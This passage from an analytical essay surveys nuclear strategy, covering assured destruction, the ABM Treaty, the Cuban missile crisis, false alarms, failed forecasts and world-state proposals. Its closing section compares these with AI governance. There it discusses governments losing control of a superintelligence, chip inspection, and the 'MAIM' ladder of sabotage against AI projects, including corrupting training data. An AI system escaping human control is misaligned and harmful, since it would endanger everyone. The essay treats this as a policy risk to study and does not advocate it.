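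To compare weapons of different sizes, analysts converted them into *equivalent megatons*. A bomb's blast spreads in three dimensions over a city that is essentially flat, so the area it destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its explosive yield. A force of *N* warheads of *Y* megatons each has *N* × *Y*^(2/3) equivalent megatons. One 10-megaton bomb counts as about 4.6 equivalent megatons, while twenty 50-kiloton warheads, which together yield only one megaton, count as about 2.7.

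McNamara's office then estimated what different numbers of delivered equivalent megatons would do to the Soviet Union of 1972, with a population of 247 million. The last column is calculated from the office's figures.

| Equivalent megatons delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Added deaths per extra 100 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | – |
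| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

The first weapons would hit the largest cities, and later ones would hit smaller towns or places already in ruins. Doubling the force from 400 to 800 weapons would destroy only one more percentage point of industry. McNamara used these diminishing returns to argue that the United States could stop building. He held the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, and the navy built 41 Polaris missile submarines.

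The curve shows where extra weapons stop adding much damage, but not how much damage would deter, and McNamara's staff had not derived their percentages from a study of Soviet leaders. McGeorge Bundy, who had served with McNamara under Kennedy, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would consider it a catastrophic blunder to bring one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history. If he was right, McNamara's standard was many times higher than needed to deter a calm government, though insuring against a desperate one, as Wohlstetter had urged, may still have been sensible.

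Assured destruction worked fairly well as a limit on spending. It gave officials an agreed standard, which they had lacked when Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb, and it did not require them to match every Soviet weapon.

### How MAD got its name

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union could also destroy American society after absorbing an attack. *Mutually assured destruction* describes this condition, in which neither side can gain by striking first. The phrase came from Brennan, who had become a critic of the policy. The clearest early source is his *New York Times* article of 24 May 1971. He pointed out that the initials of "mutual assured destruction" spelled "MAD", and thought the word aptly described anyone who made such destruction a goal. Reference works often date the phrase to 1962, which is doubtful because McNamara's staff had not yet adopted "assured destruction".

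Brennan did not deny that the condition existed, but he objected to preserving it by treaty when the two countries might defend their people instead. He had argued in 1969 that Americans should prefer live Americans to dead Russians, and he wanted both sides to build missile defences and cut their offensive forces.

His opponents replied that a defence could help an attacker more than a victim. Suppose one country has 200 interceptors, each able to stop one missile, and its rival has 1,000 missiles. If the rival strikes first, at least 800 missiles get through. If the country with the interceptors strikes first and destroys all but 150 of the rival's missiles, it may be able to stop the rest. The defence would therefore give its owner little protection from a surprise attack while making it more tempted to launch one. The rival would probably respond by building more missiles, which McNamara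 thought would cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. Each country would verify compliance using its own satellites and other technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites could now count large radars and launchers, so the treaty did not need the foreign inspectors that negotiators had disagreed over since 1946.

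A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. The United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile, so both arsenals could keep growing. The two countries had agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's retaliation, but each could still improve its ability to destroy the other's missiles on the ground. Brennan's plan would have required deep cuts in offensive forces, and these talks suggest that he would not have got them.

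### What the officers planned

The Pentagon used assured destruction to decide how many weapons to buy, but commanders' plans for using them were quite different. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, came into effect in April 1961 and combined the air force's and navy's nuclear targets. If the United States had enough warning to use its whole force, the plan called for 3,423 weapons with a total yield of 7,847 megatons. They would have struck the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe together, even if China had taken no part in the war. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that a plan which killed millions of Chinese in a war that was not theirs was not a good plan.

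That spring, Daniel Ellsberg drafted a question for the White House about how many people would die. He later recalled that the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated 275 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China alone, rising to 325 million within six months. McNamara's later standard for the Soviet Union implied roughly 50 to 60 million deaths.

Part of the difference came from the plan's purpose. American planners aimed many of the weapons at airfields, missile sites and headquarters to weaken a Soviet attack on the United States, and they preferred to strike before Soviet bombers took off. McNamara had the plan revised by 1962 so that a president could withhold attacks on cities or on China. But even after he adopted assured destruction as a standard for buying weapons, most of the targets in the American plan remained military. Soviet planners who studied American forces rather than McNamara's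 speeches would have had good reason to fear a first strike.

Soviet officers did not accept mutual vulnerability as a sensible aim either. Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky's *Military Strategy* (1962), the main Soviet text on the subject, described how to fight and win a nuclear war. The Soviet Union built shelters and put interceptors around Moscow. When McNamara and President Johnson urged Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, to limit missile defences in 1967, he answered that defence was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. Five years later his government signed the treaty anyway. It may have come to share the American reasoning, but it also had reason to fear that the United States would build the better system.

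Soviet political leaders seem to have understood what a nuclear war would do to them. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior officer of the General Staff, told American interviewers after the Cold War about an exercise in 1972. The staff told Brezhnev that an American first strike would probably kill 80 million Soviet people and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. They then asked him to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich remembered that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether this was really only an exercise.

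## How the predictions fared

By 1972, most of the deadlines people had set for a nuclear war or a world government had passed. Bertrand Russell had set the latest one, the end of the century. In "The Future of Mankind", an essay that UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950 and others cite from 1951, he expected one of three outcomes by then, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs": the end of human life, and perhaps of all other life on the planet; the death of most people and a return to barbarism for the survivors; or a single world government that held all the major weapons. Russell did not claim to know which was most likely, only that the existing system could not continue.

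### Forecasts and their conditions

C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former official who had trained as a scientist, set a much shorter deadline in his 1960 address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He predicted that if governments reached no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race accelerated and other countries joined it, then China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten. People remember him as being certain of the explosions, but his forecast depended on those three conditions. He reasoned statistically that if enough states made enough of these weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. An accident at an airfield would have fulfilled this forecast, so it was easier to meet than Russell's.

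Snow's conditions only partly held. The 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, but both arsenals kept growing. Snow could fairly say that his certainty had never applied. But he had called a test agreement a token beginning, and governments did little in the 1960s to restrict the weapons themselves.

In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), Russell also treated nuclear war as highly likely within ten years unless governments did something radical. Trevor Curnow observes in *Bertrand Russell, 'Has Man a Future?'* (2002) that governments did nothing radical and the war did not happen.

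Forecasts of how fast the bomb would spread were more specific. Carl Robichaud collects several in the magazine Asterisk. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. In February 1963 Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy a list of eight countries that might acquire them by 1973. A month later Kennedy publicly warned of 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s if efforts to limit the weapons failed. In 1964 American intelligence analysts predicted India's bomb but not Israel's, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

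| Forecast | Condition | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orwell, 1945: a few great powers never use the bomb on each other and become lasting tyrannies | The bomb stays expensive | None | No use between powers; Western elections continued, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |
| Burnham, 1947: communist conquest of the world, or an American-led world order | None; he saw no other real alternative | About a decade | Neither |
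| Urey, 1947: a Soviet stockpile, then inevitable war | No agreement on atomic control | Eight years for the stockpile; none for the war | The stockpile came on time; no war |
| Russell, 1950: extinction, barbarism or world government | Nothing unforeseeable happens | 2000 | None of the three |
| Snow, 1960: more nuclear states, then explosions | No test agreement, a faster arms race, more countries joining | Six years for the spread; ten for explosions | Only China joined by 1966; no accidental or hostile explosions |
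| Russell, 1961: nuclear war highly likely | Governments do nothing radical | About 1971 | No war |
| McNamara, 1963: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel might get the bomb | None stated | 1973 | China and Israel in time; India and South Africa later |
| Kennedy, 1963: 15 to 25 nuclear states | Efforts to limit the weapons fail | The 1970s | Seven or eight by 1979 |
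| CIA, after India's 1974 test: ten more countries had the means and the motive | None stated | None | Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea |

Orwell did best at predicting how the weapons would be used, but did badly at predicting how long the tyrannies would last. Russell's forecast failed even with its exception for unforeseeable events, because a long armed stand-off was foreseeable. Orwell had described one five years earlier.

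Many of these forecasts were also warnings, and a warning can prove false because people act on it. This is a reasonable defence of Kennedy. Robichaud concludes that only nine countries have the bomb today because most of the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it, whereas Healey had assumed that only technology held countries back. American and Soviet protection made a bomb less useful to their allies. Export controls made one harder to build, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made it riskier to try. South Africa even dismantled the six warheads it had built.

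The same defence is weaker for Burnham and Russell, because no government adopted their remedies. Fear of war may still have made leaders more careful, but that was how deterrence was supposed to work.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Many historians think the world came closest to nuclear war on 27 October 1962, according to History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger*. Khrushchev had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to offset the American lead in nuclear weapons and protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, according to The American Scholar's review of Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*. The historian Martin Sherwin recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* that McGeorge Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of 16 October that a spy plane had photographed the missiles.

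Kennedy's military advisers wanted air strikes and an invasion. He chose a naval blockade instead and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

American intelligence never detected the Soviet warheads that were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have fired at an invading army. These warheads could not have deterred an invasion, because American planners did not know about them.

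Soviet submarines near the blockade line also carried nuclear torpedoes. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and failing equipment on board. On 27 October American ships used signalling charges to try to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. Its crew had received no news for two days, and the last reports had suggested that war might be about to begin, according to Peace News. In the best-known account, the captain, Savitsky, decided that war had broken out, shouted that he would "blast them now", and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, persuaded him to surface instead. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* adds that Savitsky needed the consent of all three senior officers and that only Arkhipov refused, but calls the exact details controversial.

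Arkhipov described a different moment of danger at a Moscow conference in 1997. In the account published by the National Security Archive, B-59 was already on the surface when an American plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. Arkhipov said that Savitsky might have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or around it. He played down his own part and how close Savitsky had come to launching the torpedo, but the Archive reads his talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used it.

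The accounts agree that the crew could easily have mistaken harassment for an attack, but they disagree on whether anyone ordered the torpedo prepared. It is also unclear what a launch would have led to. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a 2002 news report, said it would almost certainly have brought annihilating American retaliation. But Kennedy would have had to order an attack on the Soviet Union, and the loss of ships at sea would not have forced him to. The danger also continued after the settlement. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on 31 October the US Navy forced another submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

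### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off and bomber crews prepared to leave, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he could not be sure. He later said he had not expected an American attack to begin with so few missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed them. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines. UnHerd calls the incident the most disturbing explanation of Russell's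 mistake, because it suggests that Russell was almost right. But Petrov did not control any missiles, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation.

### Fear and chance

The best evidence that deterrence worked comes from leaders who gave up something they wanted because the other side could retaliate. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy rejected the air strike his generals wanted. On 27 October he also chose not to retaliate after a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Khrushchev accepted a settlement that looked like a humiliation, because the American promise to remove missiles from Turkey was secret. Beloborodov, who commanded the Soviet warheads on the island, said that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war".

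Other events depended on things neither leader had chosen, which fits the subtitle of Sherwin's essay, "Nuclear Deterrence? Good Luck!" The crew that shot down the plane had no permission from Moscow. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening aboard B-59, so their caution could not have restrained Savitsky. If the best-known account is accurate, fear of death did not restrain him either, because he expected to die.

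Luck mattered less where forces were secure. In 1979 American officers could take the time to check the alarm, partly because missile submarines would have survived an attack. Wohlstetter and Morgenstern had hoped protected forces would make this possible. Yet the false alarm was dangerous only because both countries kept so many missiles ready to fire. Deterrence gave leaders a strong reason to avoid war, but it also exposed everyone to errors by captains and computers.

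### What 77 years without nuclear war prove

As of 2026, 77 years have passed since the first Soviet nuclear test. If the risk of nuclear war had been *p* every year, the chance of no nuclear war in that time would be (1 − *p*) to the 77th power.

| Constant annual risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 1.7%, Russell's 1958 estimate | About 26% |
| 3% | Just under 10% |
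| 3.8% | 5% |
| 26%, enough to make an explosion 95% likely in ten years | About one in ten billion |

By the usual statistical convention, these years rule out only constant annual risks above about 3.8 per cent, because a higher risk would produce a peace this long less than one time in twenty. Snow's near-certainty within ten years was therefore badly wrong if we set aside his conditions and treat it as a constant risk. Russell's more careful 1958 estimate remains quite possible.

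The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is some evidence that the annual risk is low. Anyone who thought in 1949 that annual risks of 0.1 and 3 per cent were equally likely should now favour the lower by nearly ten to one. Between 0.1 and 1 per cent, however, the odds are only about two to one. The difference matters because an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would leave about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war over the next century, compared with 37 per cent if the annual risk were 1 per cent.

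The risk has not been constant. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If it was one in three, and the risk in each of the other 76 years was 0.2 per cent, the chance of no war in the whole period was 57 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with a system that was generally safe except for two extremely dangerous weeks.

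If the annual risk of nuclear war falls quickly enough, the total risk never approaches certainty. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, made this point in *Is There A Way Out?*, a 1985 discussion in Harper's. If the risk was 1 per cent that year and governments cut it by a fifth every year, the total risk for all time would be about 5 per cent. The sum is correct, but it requires the annual risk to fall to about one in a million by 2026, which is hard to believe of a world with nine nuclear states. If governments cut the risk by only 2 per cent a year, the total would be about 39 per cent.

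Robert Johansen, of the World Policy Institute, argued in the same discussion that deterrence must have some chance of failing in the long run, or it would not deter. He also thought that repeated threats stay credible only if governments occasionally use the weapons. This second claim has fared poorly, since governments have gone another four decades without using them and still take nuclear threats seriously.

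The record is also biased because only survivors can look back on it. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 3 per cent annual risk of a war that kills everyone, about 96 would still have inhabitants after 77 years, and historians in all of them would find that no such war had happened. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, historians in about 926 worlds would find the same thing. Survival may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests. Philosophers disagree about how large the correction should be. Some think survival is still evidence for the lower risk, because more worlds survive under it.

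The bias does not apply to a war that destroyed a dozen cities, because billions of people would survive to record it. It also matters less for close calls, but these are hard to count. The B-59 submarine incident became widely known only forty years later, and nobody knows how often such an incident would end in war.

### Other explanations for the long peace

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other in the decades after 1945, a period the historian John Lewis Gaddis called "the long peace". Nuclear deterrence is only one possible cause.

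In 1988 the political scientist John Mueller argued that the bomb had been essentially irrelevant to keeping the peace. He thought the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter another, the victors were broadly content with the result, and Soviet leaders preferred revolution and subversion to a direct attack. He wrote that a jump from a fiftieth-floor window is more frightening than one from the fifth floor, but people content with life will avoid both. One objection is that memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second, though Mueller blamed the Second largely on Hitler. We cannot know how the Cold War would have gone without the bomb, but statesmen have often gambled on winning a conventional war, and the speed and certainty of nuclear destruction made such a gamble much harder to imagine during the Cuban missile crisis.

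Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, argued in 1964 that a great war was less likely in a world with two dominant powers, because each could watch the other closely and neither depended on its allies enough to be dragged into a fight. This may have helped, but the great powers have not fought each other since the two-power system ended in 1991 either. Waltz later gave nuclear weapons more weight in explaining peace and welcomed their gradual spread. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil mountains in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. They kept the war small, which is more consistent with the claim that the bomb limits wars than with the claim that it prevents them.

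Nina Tannenwald's work on the "nuclear taboo" explains cases that deterrence does not explain well. For example, the United States did not use atomic bombs on North Vietnam, which could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Robichaud traces the taboo to the suffering at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which made leaders recoil when they learned what nuclear war would involve. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, objects that people who come to regard the weapons as barbaric can later change their minds.

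These causes probably reinforced one another, but some would last longer than others. The threat of retaliation can deter for as long as the weapons could survive an attack, a taboo may weaken after a single use of a nuclear weapon, and the memories of world war that Mueller cites fade as the people who fought it die.

### Craig and Deudney on a world state

Craig argues that only a world state can solve the problem reliably and permanently. It would need a monopoly of force, which the sociologist Max Weber thought essential to any state. For Craig, this means control of all weapons that could be used to wage war. Without that control, the world state could not make a nuclear power obey.

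Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, once dismissed world government, but by 1960 he had decided that hydrogen bombs made it necessary. He saw no way to establish one during the Cold War. Neither superpower would disarm without being sure that the other had done the same, and only a world government could provide that assurance. But neither would accept a world government until they had settled their contest for power. The only other ways to end the rivalry were surrender and conquest, so he preferred to get by without resolving it.

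Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, agrees with Craig that separate sovereign states and nuclear weapons cannot safely coexist. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he proposes a union of mutual restraint, in which arms control institutions bind states together without a central ruler. He argues that a government covering the whole world has no foreign enemies, so it does not need the army and concentrated authority of an ordinary state. He fears that a world state with those powers could kill its own citizens, who would have nowhere to flee.

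Craig's reply is largely about who would run such a union. Deudney wants it to be liberal, and Craig argues that only the United States could organise it, so Russia and China would see it as an American empire, much as Stalin had in 1946. If they stayed out, the union would have to keep its own nuclear weapons to face theirs. If they joined, the union would still have to find hidden bombs and stop anyone from building more, and Craig doubts it could do this without becoming the powerful central authority Deudney wants to avoid. Waiting for Russia and China to become liberal would take too long for a danger Deudney calls urgent, and forcing them would risk the war he wants to prevent.

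Craig has a much stronger case on hidden weapons. Complete disarmament requires a force that can overpower any state that cheats. But his proposal requires the great powers to agree on who would command that force. He suggests that American predominance after the Cold War offered an opportunity, yet he argues that the United States refused to take the risk in 1946, when its lead was far greater.

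Craig also moves too quickly from saying that war between sovereign states is possible to saying that it will eventually happen. Garwin's sum shows that eventual war follows only if the annual risk does not fall fast enough. Deudney's institutions could therefore be worth having if they kept reducing the risk, even if they never abolished the last bomb. Craig's world state would remove the risk altogether, but to create it governments would have to disarm while each feared that another had kept a few bombs, and then trust a state that none of them could resist.

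## The comparison with AI, 2021–2026

Some people who expect artificial intelligence to become as dangerous as nuclear weapons have looked to the early nuclear age for guidance. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A government with such a system might be able to dominate all others, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone.

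Writers who compare AI with the bomb draw two lessons from the episode that seem to conflict. One is that very able people demanded world government and were wrong, so drastic proposals about AI deserve suspicion. The other is that humanity survived the Cold War partly by luck and should not count on luck again.

### Suspicion and luck

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw a version of the first lesson. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. In their account, the attempt to monopolise nuclear weapons gave way to a stand-off that nobody had to design, and they expect the same with AI. They reject a voluntary halt to development because it would be unworkable, and an American monopoly because it would invite attack. They also dismiss a camp that opposes all restrictions,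 partly in the belief that controls on AI chips would lead to a one-world government. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose agreements to limit AI.

The alarmed scientists did rather well on technical matters, and the physicists forecast the Soviet bomb much better than General Groves did. The federalists went wrong when they claimed to have ruled out every alternative to world government, although Bernard Brodie had already made a case for deterrence. Their mistake is a reason to be suspicious when someone says today that only a treaty, or only a race, can save us, and to ask how carefully that person has examined the other options. Reassuring forecasts need the same scrutiny, since Groves was wrong too.

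Matthew Rendall, who has written on the history of the bomb, firmly advocates the second lesson. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the absence of nuclear war has made governments complacent, despite the "statistical near-certainty" that deterrence will fail in the long run. They fear that early success in controlling AI could have the same effect.

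An essay published in Foreign Affairs by the end of September 2026 makes a similar case. Its evidence includes an American U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis. The fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the essay, repeats in its headline the essay's warning that luck can run out. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, published a Russian translation of the essay's first part.

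Luck certainly played a part in 1962, but, as Richard Garwin's calculation showed, failure becomes nearly certain only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. The lesson also does not favour any particular remedy, since it could support a treaty, a slower race or better safeguards.

The two lessons are compatible, since Russell may have been right that the danger was large but wrong that only a world government could meet it. However, the two technologies may differ in how much people can learn from a narrow escape. Washington and Moscow both survived the Cuban missile crisis and were able to set up an emergency line the following year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people lose control of a rapidly improving AI, they may not get a second chance. If so, governments will have to learn from smaller failures.

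### What the Baruch Plan teaches

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan in 2021 with AI in mind, and Hatz (2025) summarises their conclusions in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. They found that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive, and that influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. Support eroded as the Cold War set in, governments defended their sovereignty and politicians manoeuvred at home. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, which made it harder for officials to think a policy through and for rivals to trust each other. They think the episode widens the range of ideas that people can reasonably propose for AI, but warn that it is a single case and that the historical record may be biased.

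A serious hearing in Washington was not enough, because Stalin was already building a bomb and the moment of openness may have existed only on the American side. Hatz also reports a less hopeful reading by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think rivals will see any plan that locks in one country's lead as unfair. They point out that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. On that view, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on much until they share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be.

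Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most of their arguments do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and some cite the boldness of 1946 to justify being bold now. Her finding is a fair reply to critics who simply list differences between the technologies. But she left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so her sample favours people who already found the comparison useful.

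### Checking, sequence and punishment

Several people have proposed agreements modelled on nuclear ones. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wants an AI treaty with inspections, according to the Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has often cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear plants. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would let countries own powerful chips only if their domestic regulation was good enough. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and deny chips to countries that stay out.

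Most of these schemes depend on treating chips as the 1946 planners treated uranium. The most capable models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. They want sellers to record where every advanced chip goes, inspectors to visit data centres, and chips to report their location by measuring signal delays.

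AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI has no real equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Computing power comes closest, but chips emit no detectable radiation. The larger problem is that developers keep learning to do more with less computing power. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, about 400 chips would be enough, and inspectors who could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips would have little hope of finding one with 400. Nobody could reduce the uranium needed for a bomb in this way. Rendall and colleagues expect that improved methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so controlling chips may delay it but will not work for as long as the planners of 1946 hoped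 controlling uranium would.

Inspectors would also face the difficulty that led Oppenheimer's group to reject inspection alone, since the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous successor. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) begins its warnings from arms control with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the two sides differed only on how many inspections a year each would allow on its own soil. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes at a distance. An AI treaty may similarly cover what outsiders can see, such as very large data centres, and leave out research that would fit in an ordinary office.

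Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could inspect data centres. A program would read the code inside and report only whether the owner was following the rules, so no foreign official would learn any secrets. This might ease the old Soviet objection that inspectors would be spies. But both governments would have to trust the program, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

The steps of an agreement look easier to order than they did in 1946. The United States then had bombs and would have had to give them up, whereas nobody has announced a superintelligence, so two governments could agree to stop short of one without either destroying anything first. A halt would still favour the leader, and the country behind would wonder what its rival was hiding. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead and then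 lead an international safety regime. This resembles the American proposal of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its monopoly last. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait passively for the United States to set terms. They add that a monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States as well as deter one abroad.

Punishment might be less crude than in Baruch's plan, which could threaten a great power with little except war. A group of chip-making countries could cut off supplies to a violator. Engineers might also design chips to stop working unless the supplier renews a licence. These measures would hurt a country that imported its chips but not one that made its own. The Foreign Affairs essay finds a similar pattern in nuclear history. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, while Israel, India, Pakistan and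 North Korea were determined enough to build the bomb anyway. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost. People overestimate the effect of treaties and inspectors and underestimate that of the superpowers' leverage over weaker states. The United States and China don't have that kind of leverage over each other.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The historian Niall Ferguson complained in The Free Press that the AI race has no strategic thinker to match the Henry Kissinger of 1957. Hendrycks and colleagues had by then made a detailed attempt at a theory. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. The argument runs as follows:

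1. A government that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it could dominate its rivals. If it loses control, it could destroy them.
2. The rivals are in danger either way, so they have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They can stop it, because spies, hackers and missiles can all reach data centres or the people who run them.
4. The builder cannot protect the project at a bearable cost.
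5. Governments that understand this will not try for dominance.

The fourth step gets the most practical detail. A data centre above ground cannot survive hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground centre would be hard to cool and enlarge, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Even a finished bunker would not stop hackers or disloyal employees.

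Rivals would have a ladder of possible attacks. The last column below is an inference from the kind of attack.

| Rung | Example | Would the victim know? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and files | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, or making chips fail more often | Perhaps not |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a cooling system or a nearby power plant | Yes, but perhaps not who did it |
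| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues say that this is already the default and needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation. They still want governments to maintain it, as the superpowers did when they limited missile defences in 1972. They recommend that each side make clear which acts would bring which response, develop cyberattacks so that it does not have to use missiles, and build its data centres far from cities. They also want governments to open those centres to inspection, so that nobody bombs one that only serves customers.

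The important difference from nuclear deterrence is that a state that sabotages a laboratory acts because it fears what the laboratory may produce, before anyone has harmed it, while nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. Sabotage is closer to preventive war, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "preventive". They cite Russell as having proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though he actually recommended an ultimatum.

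The penalty is also different. Brodie thought that even a small chance of retaliation could deter an aggressor who stood to lose his cities. A government that races for superintelligence and fails may lose little except the project. The table gives illustrative figures for how often sabotage would have to work before racing stopped being worthwhile on average.

| Situation | Value of success | Loss if sabotaged | Sabotage must succeed more than |
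|---|---|---|---|
| Only the project is at stake | 100 | 10 | 91% of the time |
| Leaders see a 5% chance that success ends in a catastrophe costing 1,000 | 45 | 10 | 82% of the time |
| Rivals also threaten other assets | 100 | 100 | 50% of the time |

Sabotage alone therefore has to be extremely reliable. It can be less reliable if rivals also threaten power grids or ports, but then they face Dulles's problem, because it is hard to believe that a government would start a war with a nuclear power over a training run. The second row helps only if leaders take the danger seriously.

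### Four conditions from the 1950s

By 1960 strategists had a fair idea of what deterrence required. Each side had to be able to see the threat, and the means of retaliation had to survive an attack. Leaders needed some notion of the damage they would suffer, and fear of that damage had to be able to restrain them.

Visibility is a weak point for MAIM. Satellites could count missile launchers, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capabilities are hard to count and that tests of them are imprecise. A rival might see a huge data centre from space without knowing whether the system inside had begun to improve itself. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies would take no more than an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. That may well be true today. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a stand-off as stable only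 if each side has enough visibility and ability to sabotage, and notes that governments could increase both.

The second condition means something different in MAIM, where the data centres are supposed to stay vulnerable and the rival's ability to attack them has to survive. The next software update may close a hacker's way into a network, and a country ahead in AI could use its lead to find and fix such gaps. Missiles are much harder to neutralise. MAIM is therefore most robust at the steps in escalation that governments would be most reluctant to take.

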